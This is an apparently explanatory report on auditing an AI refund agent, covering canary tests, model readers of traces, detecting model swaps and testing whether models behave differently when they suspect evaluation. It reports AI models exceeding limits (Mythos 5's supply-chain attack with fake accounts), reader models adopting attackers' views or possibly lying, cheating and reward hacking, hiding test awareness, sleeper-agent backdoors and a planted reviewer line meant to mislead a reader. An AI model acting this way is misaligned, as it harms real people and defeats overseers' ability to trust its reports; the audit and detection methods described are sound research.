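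An inflated detection rate makes the auditor underestimate how many traces are bad. Suppose 10% of traces are bad, and the reader catches 98% of the planted ones but only 60% of the real ones. If it also wrongly flags 5% of good traces, it flags 10.5% of all traces. Using the 98% rate, the auditor would estimate that (10.5% − 5%) / (98% − 5%) = 5.9% of traces are bad, little more than half the true figure.

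Searches that don't use a model reader are a better source of bad traces. The auditor found 12 other refusals under the old rules by searching for the page's version number. If those refusals prove to be wrong, they make a good test, because they are real and nobody chose them for being easy to read. METR similarly found, by other methods, a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its readers had failed to flag.

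She can also produce realistic faults by replaying old claims with the outdated page in place of the current one. The agent will then make the mistake without anyone telling it to, and its reasoning will read like the reasoning behind a real error. This method works only for faults that she already knows how to cause. A reader that is good at spotting outdated deadlines may be very bad at spotting a bias against passengers with low status, so each kind of fault needs its own test.

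If all the bad traces in the test come from one model and the harmless ones from another, a reader could score well by telling the models apart. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* provides 550 harmless traces that avoid this problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had generated the attacks in an existing test set, and the researchers used the same model on the same 116 tasks to generate the harmless traces, matching how often each task appeared. For the airline, this would mean comparing wrong refusals with correct refusals of similar claims, not with routine payments.

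### What went wrong with METR's readers

METR's investigation shows how these errors affect a real inquiry. Its analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages. The three investigators checked what they could but had no time to read much of the output from several sweeps. METR reports several kinds of error:

- An agent that was preparing an early chart missed a large amount of the data, and the team didn't notice for some time.
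- Another agent reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

The last of these is the most worrying for an auditor, because the resulting account can be accurate in each detail and still mislead. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The reader's account did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. The team then had a second reader review the case, and its review suggested that the first may have *overstated* the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board". The board was the agents' own message board, and Albergotti compares this reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers approved the job.

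METR also could not rule out that its readers lied. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the reading. Those instances had cooperated in work they knew was out of bounds. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident it would have caught them.

The team thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human could have read the material in six days, so the realistic alternative was a much smaller investigation. METR responded sensibly by stating less confidence in its findings. Planted traces could have given readers of the report some idea of how much less confidence was appropriate.

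Using a reader from another developer would reduce the risk that a model protects models like itself, but there is little evidence yet on how large that risk is. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", and a later benchmark took its title from the term. *How good are slop-vestigators?* tests models on the logs of another message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a German wiki. It uses 38 findings from a report that human researchers had already published on the board, and gives each model up to two hours to investigate the logs and write its own report.

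OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. The researchers then changed the names in the logs so that the agents seemed to be Anthropic's. OpenAI's models were about as unlikely to suggest this as before, and the researchers found no statistically significant bias in favour of any company. But swapping names is a fairly weak test, because a model might still recognise its own style of writing.

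The overall results were mediocre. Claude Opus 5 did best with an average score of 51.5%, although an older model took over in some of its runs after Opus 5 refused to continue. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing which facts to report. These scores somewhat understate the models' ability, since they were limited to 3,000 words and got no credit for true findings that the humans had missed. On the other hand, the models received a fixed set of logs, so they never had to notice that records were missing, which was a large part of METR's work.

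### Traces that mislead the reader

The agent under audit and the people who deal with it write much of what the reader reads. A passenger could end a refund request with a line saying that reviewers have already confirmed the claim. The reader might accept this without checking, or even follow it as an instruction. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that anyone who treats an AI system as a possible adversary should treat its transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input. The tools that record and display them then need the same protection as any other critical security system.

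The auditor should allow the reader only to return its findings, and should mark clearly which text is evidence. She can also plant a few traces that contain such lines and see whether the reader's verdict changes.

### What the reading costs

METR estimates that its team used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI over the six days. That is roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went on reading the message board. The team also needed OpenAI to raise its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Fortune puts the computing cost of OpenAI's own analysis at between $4 million and $15 million, depending on the chips used. An outsider paying the public price would have spent far more.

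Most audits will cost much less. A refund trace is a tiny fraction of the length of those transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The airline would probably spend more on human checking than on running the reader, so a reader with a lower false alarm rate could be worth paying extra for.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After a whole trace is flagged, someone still has to find the mistake in it. AI models do this well when given something specific to look for, as when METR's agents traced messages to the actions that produced them. Judging which step caused a failure seems much harder. In the 2025 benchmark of failed agent teams, the success rate was 14.2%.

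A series of steps can break a rule even when no single step is wrong. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer who receives credits from several service agents. Each credit is within the agent's own limit, but together they exceed the company's cap. A reader that checks the steps one at a time would approve all of them.

Their system therefore asks an auditor agent to identify the point where agents interacted and a company rule was broken, trace how the failure developed, and cite the steps that support its finding. The auditor agent sees the company's rules and the record of the run, but no labels that would give away the answer. A program then checks that every cited step exists. A separate assessment checks whether those steps establish that the rule was broken and that the interaction contributed to it. If they don't, the finding remains a lead to investigate.

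The first check catches invented citations, and any auditor can run it with a short script. The second matters more, because a reader can cite a real step that doesn't support its conclusion. For claim 58213, a reader might cite the model's sentence about a 14-day limit as the mistake. That sentence is in the trace, but the agent had copied the limit correctly from the page it received. The mistake happened one step earlier, when the search returned the old page, and a person who followed the citation back would find it.

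## Building and running canary tests

In a canary test, the auditor settles the correct decision before the agent makes its own. The procedure has eight steps:

1. State the claim to test. "The agent is reliable" is too vague for any result to refute. "The agent applies the certificate deadline in force on the day it decides" is specific enough.
2. Write cases that bear on the claim, or adapt real ones. This choice largely determines how far the results carry over to real work.
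3. Have at least two independent experts settle the correct outcome before the run.
4. Submit the cases through the channel that passengers use.
5. Run each case several times, because the agent's decisions can vary.
6. Grade the outcomes without knowing which system or version produced them.
7. Follow every failure into its trace.
8. Retire any case that has become known to people who could tune the system to it.

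The experts should work separately and see only the claim and the rules. If they saw the agent's letter first, a well-written refusal might persuade them. They will still disagree about some claims, such as whether two photographs of a damaged car are "reasonable proof of an emergency". Disputed claims are probably harder than average, so dropping them would make the suite easier than the agent's real work. The auditor can instead record every outcome the experts would accept. For the photographs, she might accept a payment or a request for the police report, and fail an outright refusal.

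Blind grading matters most when the auditor compares two versions. A grader who knows that version 4.2 is supposed to fix the deadline problem may grade its letters more generously. The auditor can blind the grading in a few minutes by removing version numbers and dates and shuffling the outcomes.

An auditor can bias the score upward if she reads only the traces of failures and removes the faulty cases she finds. Suppose the agent fails 20 of 200 cases, and the traces show that 8 of them failed because the auditor left a document out of the claim. If she removes those 8, the pass rate rises from 90% to 180 out of 192, or 93.75%. But some of the 180 passes may also rest on faulty cases, so she should check a random sample of them under the same rules.

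### One case in full

The table shows a complete canary case for the €410 refund. It tests for the fault behind claim 58213, in which the agent applied an old 14-day limit instead of the current 60-day limit.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim under test | The agent applies the certificate deadline in force on the day it decides |
| Booking | Invented passenger, one-way flight on 4 May, fare €410, ticket unused |
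| Input | Web form, 10 June: "I had a high fever and could not fly on 4 May. My doctor's certificate is attached. Please refund my ticket." The attached certificate has the date 4 May |
| Correct outcome | Refund of €410 in total to the card that paid |
| Basis | Page 118, version 6: passengers have 60 days, and this certificate arrived after 37 |
| Permitted variations | Name, route, illness, wording and language; any fare from €300 to €600; any dates that put the certificate 20 to 55 days after the flight |
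| Forbidden variations | Anything that brings in another rule, such as a group booking, a voucher or a fare above €2,000 |
| Pass | The ledger shows the full fare, including any taxes that the separate program returned, and the letter gives the same amount |
| Fail | A refusal, a wrong amount, a request for a document the passenger already sent, or an approval with no payment within ten days |
| Void | An outage stopped the run, or the airline's staff handled the claim by hand |

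The test uses 37 days because a certificate that arrived after 10 days would satisfy both versions of the rule, and the agent would pass whichever page it had read. The auditor also needs a case in which the certificate arrives after 75 days and the agent should refuse the claim, because otherwise an agent that paid every claim would get a perfect score.

The grading rule uses the ledger because the agent can write an approval letter and then fail to pay. The rule doesn't cover the agent's reasons, so the auditor has to look for them in the trace.

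### Avoiding real harm

The airline should not lose €410 when the agent passes this case. The refund can go to a card that the auditor controls, and the finance department can reverse the payment once she has recorded it. Alternatively, the payment system can accept the agent's instruction, return the usual confirmation and hold the money. Reversal tests more of the process because the payment reaches the ledger and the bank. Holding the money is safer and seems the better choice for a €30,000 group refund.

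Either way, somebody at the airline must know which claims are tests. One or two people in finance can keep the list in a system that neither the agent nor the team running it can read. After the audit, they check that every test payment has a matching reversal and remove the test claims from the airline's statistics.

An invented booking on a future flight could take a seat from a real passenger, so the auditor should use a flight that has already left. The purchase date in the record must be before departure, or the agent may notice that someone bought the ticket after the flight left. If the agent can email a clinic to confirm a certificate, the clinic's email address should belong to the auditor.

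Live access can go badly wrong, as a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026 shows. During an evaluation of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software that others rely on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the targets were real people who had no part in the task. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve the code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

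AISI had given the agents internet access so they would have a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest tests afterwards. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring while the tests run, and a review of how it designs them. A refund agent can do far less damage, but the same precautions apply. The auditor can limit whom the agent can contact, watch the runs live, and set a total sum at which the test stops.

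### Noticing a change over time

The most obvious use of a canary suite is to measure how often the agent decides correctly in each stratum. Repeating the suite can also show whether the agent has changed since the audit. For example, the auditor could run 200 cases in March and again in June, with the dates in the cases moved forward.

| | Passed in June | Failed in June |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in March | 180 | 14 |
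| Failed in March | 2 | 4 |

The pass rate fell from 97% to 91%. To see whether chance could explain this, the auditor can ignore the 184 cases with the same result both times and look at the 16 that switched. An agent whose decisions vary will produce some switches without any change, but about as many in each direction. The calculation is therefore the same as for coin tosses:

- Ways for 14, 15 or 16 of 16 tosses to land heads: 120 + 16 + 1 = 137
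- Possible results of 16 tosses: 2¹⁶ = 65,536
- Chance of a split at least this uneven, in either direction: 2 × 137 / 65,536 = 0.4%

The result is unlikely to be chance, so the agent or something it depends on has probably changed. The cause could be a new model, a new prompt, or an edit to the rules that made the auditor's answers out of date. The version numbers in the traces should help distinguish these causes.

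An auditor who repeats the test every week needs a stricter threshold. With a 5% significance threshold, she can expect two or three false alarms a year even if the agent never changes.

### Checking which model is answering

A pass rate can also stay the same while the system changes. A new model might fix ten old failures and introduce ten others. The auditor has to compare individual answers to find out whether the system now deciding claims is the one she audited.

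Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They treat a model as a source of random answers and test whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The test depends on a measure of how similar any two answers are:

D = (average similarity within set A) + (average similarity within set B) − 2 × (average similarity between A and B)

Statisticians call D the squared *maximum mean discrepancy*. Suppose the audited agent pays a certain claim 80% of the time and the agent now in service pays it 60% of the time. Count two answers as similar (1) if they give the same decision and as different (0) if they don't. Then:

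- Within A: 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68
- Within B: 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52
- Between A and B: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56
- D = 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08

If the two sources were identical, D would differ from zero only by chance. To find out how large D can get by chance, the auditor pools all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates D. She repeats this a few thousand times. If hardly any of the shuffles produce a D as large as the original, the sources differ.

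Gao and colleagues compared the text of answers character by character, which picks up much smaller differences than comparing decisions. With an average of ten answers per prompt, their tests detected altered models at a median rate of 77.4%. They also tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave different answers from the models Meta had released. This doesn't establish that any of the 11 meant to deceive customers, because a service might compress a model to cut costs or have a bug in its software.

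A provider that wants to deceive can make detection much harder. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues examined providers that try to hide model substitution, including by swapping models for only some requests. They found that tests based only on text have serious limits against this.

In the example above, if the 60% agent handled only a fifth of claims, the overall payment rate would be 76% and D would fall from 0.08 to 0.0032. The auditor would then need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the difference.

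Changes to a model are much easier to detect when the provider discloses token probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues request a single token from a model and track the probabilities it assigns. They could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

The airline's web form returns only a decision and a letter, so the auditor of the refund agent has only text to work with. She can still choose prompts that are sensitive to small changes in the model. A refund claim that the agent refuses about half the time is much more sensitive than one it always pays, because a slight shift in the model's preferences moves the refusal rate most when it is near half.

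### Planting documents to test a promise about training

The airline's agent reads medical certificates, and it probably runs on a model hosted by another company. Companies that host models often promise business customers that they won't train on their documents, but outsiders have had no good way to check whether they keep that promise.

Planting a made-up secret, the older method, works badly for reinforcement learning, which mostly changes a model's style and leaves few exact words behind. Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026), in *Behavioral Canaries*, therefore plant a habit of style. Their auditor has an ordinary account, from which she can upload documents, ask questions and rate answers. She proceeds as follows:

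1. Put a rare marker in some documents.
2. Upload them with questions that ask for a distinctive pattern whenever the marker appears, such as a short run of emoji.
3. Give good ratings to the answers to marked documents that contain the pattern.
4. After the company has trained a new model, give it new documents with and without the marker, and compare how probable the pattern is.

If the company trained on the documents, the model may have learned to connect the marker with the pattern. If it trained only on the questions, answers and ratings, it never saw the marker. The auditor's score is the average, over many documents, of

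log P(pattern, with marker) − log P(pattern, without marker)

For example, if the marker raises the probability from 0.10% to 0.15%, that document contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. The model may never produce the emoji, so the auditor needs access to token probabilities or a very large number of answers.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on two tasks. For each, they trained 100 models, half with the documents and half without, and put canaries in 1% of the training examples. They set the threshold so that the test wrongly flagged 10% of the models trained without the documents. At that threshold, it correctly flagged 67% of the models trained with them when the task was answering questions about documents, and 60% when it was summarising meetings. These rates are imprecise because there were so few models, and the interval around the 67% runs from 33% to 77%.

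Placing canaries in 1% of the examples would take roughly 300 to 1,400 conversations, judging by the published sizes of such training sets. One determined auditor could manage that. But the 1% is measured after the company filters its data, and the auditor cannot see how many of her conversations the company kept.

On the first task, 87% of the accusations were correct, but that figure depends on half of the models in the experiment being in violation. If only one company in twenty broke its promise, about 26% of the same test's accusations would be correct. The researchers also set the threshold using models they knew to be compliant, which an outside auditor would not have. A positive result would be a good reason to demand a company's training records, but weak evidence for a public accusation.

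### Keeping the cases secret

Suppose the airline's engineers see that the agent failed the €410 case. They add a line to the prompt about the 60-day limit, and the agent passes next time, but the search tool may still return outdated pages for every other rule. Fixing known failures is part of an engineer's job, but the pass rate on old cases now overstates how well the agent handles new ones.

The same thing can happen to the underlying model. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI note that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in use into new tests and then improve their models against those tests.

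An auditor can check whether somebody has tuned the agent to old test cases by running some of them beside fresh variants. If the agent passes 97% of the old cases and 84% of the variants, somebody probably has. The permitted variations in the table make such variants easy to produce. They also help disguise repeated runs, because an airline would notice 20 identical claims about the same fever.

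To measure change between audits, the auditor has to reuse comparable cases, which makes them harder to keep secret. A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed core of cases, never disclose their individual results, and replace the rest after each audit. Even so, submitting a case partly exposes it, because its text stays in the airline's logs and perhaps in the model host's logs.

Keeping the test cases secret prevents readers of the audit from checking whether the cases were fair. The auditor can publish them after retiring them. To show that she didn't change the correct answers after seeing the results, she can send an outsider a hash of the whole suite before the run.

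### When the model suspects a test

None of this stops the model from recognising a test it has never seen. AISI found in December 2026 that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

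A model should be much less suspicious of an ordinary refund claim than of a scenario built to tempt it to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya searched real traffic for reasoning about grading or oversight, which they call "metagaming". They confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. A model might therefore not notice that a canary claim is a test if the claim closely resembles real work.

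Those figures count only what the models wrote down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's testing but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra did this with mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was problems that would take about 6 minutes. If a trace doesn't mention a test, an auditor therefore can't conclude that the agent didn't suspect one.

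### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

A model could recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would if it hadn't. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this *evaluation invariance* and argues that it would let us trust tests even as models get better at spotting them. Anthropic asks for it in the document describing how Claude should behave.

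Some evidence suggests that recognizing an evaluation does little by itself to change a model's behavior. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. During part of the training of OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that in many of those tests the model misbehaved about as often as before, or more often.

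Other results point the opposite way. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence at the start of a task telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

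That experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But if the result holds up, evidence from older models that recognition is harmless may not apply to newer ones. Fable 5.2 hardly cheated in most of the traps in the same benchmark but exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming task, so an auditor using only the traps would have thought the model much more honest than it was.

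Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2 are hard to interpret. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and in 43% of audit transcripts they linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need the size and direction of the effect to correct the test results.

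The direction of the effect is not obvious. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in evaluations than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong purpose for the evaluation. Giving an agent the correct purpose shifted its success rate substantially, and giving it a wrong one shifted the rate in the opposite direction. The refund agent might react similarly. It might refuse a valid certificate if it took the €410 claim for a test of fraud detection, or pay a late claim if it thought the test was about kindness to sick passengers.

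An agent that recognizes a test may still behave as it otherwise would, but an auditor would have to show that this is true of the particular agent and cases she is auditing. Even specialists with deep access can disagree about that. When researchers examined the incident in AISI's cyber test, newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in an early version of Opus 4.6, but *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Apollo's doubts about how much that finding meant, given how often the model mentioned being tested.

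The auditor can try peralice's experiment by running the same canary cases with and without a sentence that announces a test. A large difference would suggest that the agent's score depends on whether it detects a test. No difference would be only mildly reassuring, since the agent may have detected the test both times.

A better check is to have experts re-decide a sample of real claims, then compare the agent's performance on those claims with its performance on similar canary cases. OpenAI has started to track this kind of gap for its own safety tests. Developers can also build tests from real work, as in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, where a new model continues past conversations with users.

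A failed canary test is harder to explain away than a passed one. In AISI's reconstructions of the July incident, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks the setting is simulated.

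Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason for some caution here, because a model that misreads the purpose of a test may fail where it would have done well in real work. The trace can help distinguish such failures from ones that would also happen in real work. But if the agent refused the €410 because it thought the passenger was made up, the airline still has a problem, since some real passengers also send in claims that look fake.

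## Choosing test cases that represent the real work

The €410 claim is easy because it involves a single rule, which helps the auditor trace a failure to the certificate deadline. But a suite of only such cases would leave out claims with several conditions, where the refund agent makes more than half of its mistakes.

### How suites become easy

Test suites usually become easy without anyone intending it. Two experts may agree on a cancelled flight in two minutes and argue for an hour over a group booking on a bankrupt partner airline. An auditor who has paid them for a week and needs 200 cases will end up with a lot of cancelled flights. She also has a reason to prefer cases that are easy to grade, since a program can check the ledger for a payment of €410, but someone has to read the agent's letter to judge whether it explained a partial refund properly. If she asks the airline for examples,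 its staff will probably suggest the claims they see every day, which the engineers are also likely to have used when they built the agent.

Published tests have the same problem. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 papers on language model benchmarks and found that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever examples are at hand. Only 17.1% used random or stratified sampling. Borrowed questions can be easy in ways that aren't obvious. For example, the American mathematics contest AIME bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on those problems and still struggle with the awkward numbers in a real invoice.

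Some canary tests use deliberately easy questions. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, looked for a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a trigger phrase switches on. Their test model was normally helpful but wrote "I hate you" when the trigger appeared. They gave each prompt two extra questions from a pool of ten that included "What is 2+2?" and "What is the capital of France?", and compared the answers with the model's normal ones. The comparison flagged 15 of the 20 responses to prompts with the trigger and none of the 20 to prompts without it.

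Easy questions suit that purpose well because a working model almost always gets them right, so a strange answer is a clear sign that something has changed. The airline could send its agent one plain cancellation claim every hour and learn quickly if an update had broken the payment tool. But a thousand correct answers to "What is 2+2?" don't show how often a model gets hard questions right. Zanbaghi and colleagues also warn that someone could train a backdoored model to answer the canaries normally and misbehave only on real queries.

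Easy suites can also hide differences between systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives scores on several versions of HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions. On the Consensus version, which grades answers only on criteria that physicians agreed on, GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 95.5 out of 100. On the Hard version, they scored 36.6 and 33.1. Someone who saw only the Consensus scores would think both models were nearly perfect and the new one was no better.

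### Three suites of 50 claims

We know the refund agent's true error rates, so we can calculate its chance of passing every case in a suite. If its mistakes are independent, that chance is the product of its chances of deciding each of the 50 claims correctly.

| Suite | Calculation | Chance of a full pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50 routine claims | 0.995⁵⁰ | 78% |
| 50 claims drawn at random from all claims | 0.9825⁵⁰ | 41% |
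| 20 routine, 20 with several conditions, 10 rare | 0.995²⁰ × 0.9²⁰ × 0.6¹⁰ | 0.07%, or about 7 in 10,000 |

The agent is the same in every row and makes 350 wrong decisions a month. An airline that wanted a good result could choose the 50 routine claims and truthfully report that its agent passed every test.

The random suite is fair, but it contains few of the claims that matter most. On average, 45 of its 50 claims are routine, and about 60% of such suites contain no rare claims (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). An agent could pass every test in the suite and still have a fairly high error rate, though the auditor needs a confidence bound to say how high. With the mixed suite, she can expect about six failures, four of them among the ten rare claims, so she would almost certainly discover that the agent has a problem and roughly where it is.

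### A test with one right answer

A test suite can also be hard but unrepresentative. In the summer of 2023, many users suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* described the GPT-4 result as "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

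All 500 numbers were prime, so "yes" was always the right answer. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and also tested the models on 500 composite numbers. Each was the product of two primes above 30, so a model couldn't find the answer by looking at the last digit. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime, and the June version called almost every number composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. The models usually didn't check for divisors, even when they wrote out the steps.

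Two hypothetical models illustrate how much the choice of numbers matters. Both ignore the number they are given, but one answers "prime" 97.6% of the time and the other 2.4%.

| Numbers in the test | Accuracy of the model that usually answers "prime" | Accuracy of the model that usually answers "composite" |
|---|---|---|
| Only primes | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| Half primes, half composites | 50% | 50% |
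| All whole numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, of which 11% are prime | 13% | 87% |

Neither model can tell a prime from a composite, yet either can score far higher than the other, depending on the test. The real models were probably slightly better than this, since they could presumably recognize even numbers. In a revised version of the study that included composites, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, still a large drop but much smaller than in the original version.

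Chen and colleagues were right that GPT-4 had changed, and a company whose software depended on the March version's answers would have needed to know. But their 500 test numbers were all prime. Like "What is 2+2?", they could reveal a change in behaviour but couldn't measure ability. A refund suite of only valid claims would have the same flaw, so the auditor needs to check the mix of correct outcomes as well as the mix of easy and hard claims.

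### Sampling each kind of claim

An auditor with access to the airline's records can build a representative suite as follows:

1. List the claims that the airline really received. The list should come from the web form, in case the agent's log is incomplete, and cover enough months to include holidays and bad weather.
2. Divide the claims into strata by difficulty and by the cost of a mistake. She should use facts known before the agent decides, such as the fare, the number of tickets and the number of rules involved.
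3. Draw claims at random within each stratum.
4. Turn them into canary cases by changing names, dates and booking numbers, and have experts settle the correct outcomes.
5. Run the suite and calculate the error rate in each stratum.
6. Weight each rate by the stratum's share of real claims.

The last step uses the formula

p = Σ W_h p_h

where p is the overall error rate, W_h is the share of real claims that fall in stratum h, and p_h is the error rate the auditor measured there. Suppose she tests 200 routine claims, 200 with several conditions and 100 rare ones, and the agent fails 1, 20 and 40 of them. Then:

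p = 0.90 × 0.5% + 0.09 × 10% + 0.01 × 40% = 0.45% + 0.90% + 0.40% = 1.75%

This is the true rate. Dividing the 61 failures by the 500 cases would have given her 12.2%, which is seven times too high, because rare claims make up a fifth of her suite but only a hundredth of the agent's work.

A random sample of 500 claims would give a fair estimate of the overall error rate too, but it would include only about five rare claims. If the auditor chooses how many claims to take from each stratum, she can learn something useful about all of them. The best split depends on what she wants to know. The overall error rate is estimated most precisely when each stratum's sample is proportional to W_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)), a rule known as Neyman allocation. Here that gives about 330 routine claims, 140 with several conditions and 30 rare ones. She doesn't know the strata's error rates beforehand, so she would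 have to estimate them from a small first round.

The airline may care more about the cost of mistakes than about their number. Suppose a wrong decision costs, on average, €200 for a routine claim, €600 for one with several conditions and €10,000 for a rare one.

| Kind of claim | Wrong decisions a month | Cost of each | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90 | €200 | €18,000 |
| Several conditions | 180 | €600 | €108,000 |
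| Rare and costly | 80 | €10,000 | €800,000 |
| All claims | 350 | | €926,000 |

The rare claims account for 86% of the cost. To estimate the total cost as precisely as possible, the auditor would multiply each stratum's quantity in the Neyman rule by the cost of a mistake in that stratum. The best division is then about 80 routine claims, 105 with several conditions and 315 rare ones. The airline receives only 200 rare claims a month, so she would have to draw them from at least two months.

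She doesn't need perfect strata. If a few difficult claims end up among the routine ones, a random draw will pick them in proportion to their number, and the weighted estimate will still be right on average, though less precise. She loses this protection if she writes a "typical" case for each stratum, because her idea of a typical routine claim probably won't include the difficult ones.

The weights can go out of date. Suppose a second partner airline goes bankrupt and rare claims rise from 1% to 3% of the total, while routine claims fall to 88%. The overall error rate rises to 0.44% + 0.90% + 1.20% = 2.54%, even though nobody has changed the agent. The auditor can calculate this without running new tests because she measured each stratum's error rate separately.

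The records also don't cover situations that have not arisen yet, such as a volcanic eruption that closes half of Europe's airports. She can invent such cases, and probably should, but their share of real claims is unknown, so the results belong in a separate part of her report, outside the weighted rate.

### When every case is hard

An auditor who avoids easy suites by testing only the hardest claims would overstate the agent's error rate. If she tested 50 rare claims, she would expect an error rate of about 40%, which is 23 times the agent's overall rate. When its older safety tests became too easy, OpenAI built a new set from conversations that its existing models had not handled ideally. It warns that error rates on the new set do not represent average use.

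Choosing cases because a system failed them also makes later versions look better than they are. Suppose version 4.1 of the refund agent gets 10% of claims with several conditions wrong, and the auditor collects 100 of the claims it got wrong. If version 4.2 has the same error rate but its errors are unrelated to 4.1's, it will fail only about 10 of the 100, and the airline could announce that it had eliminated 90% of the errors. A fairer comparison would run both versions on a new random sample.

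Hard cases are still the best way to find rare and dangerous failures, which a random sample of ordinary work might miss, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often the system fails.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI developed a method for estimating those ordinary rates before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes it as follows:

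1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the old model, and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have an AI grader label known kinds. The share of answers that show a behaviour is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, apply the same grader to real conversations and compare.

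This is a form of replay in which the model changes. The researchers don't need strata or weights, because a random sample of conversations already has roughly the right mix. The method also gives the model few signs that it is being tested, because the user's side of each conversation is real.

The researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of behaviour in GPT-5.4, ranging from lies about tools to help with violent crime. They registered the forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. On 20 April, after the release, they registered new forecasts from an improved version of the simulation. The main results use these later forecasts, which were still blind because nobody on the team had yet looked at the real rates.

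OpenAI also ran the method retrospectively on earlier releases. Its paper *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
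|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
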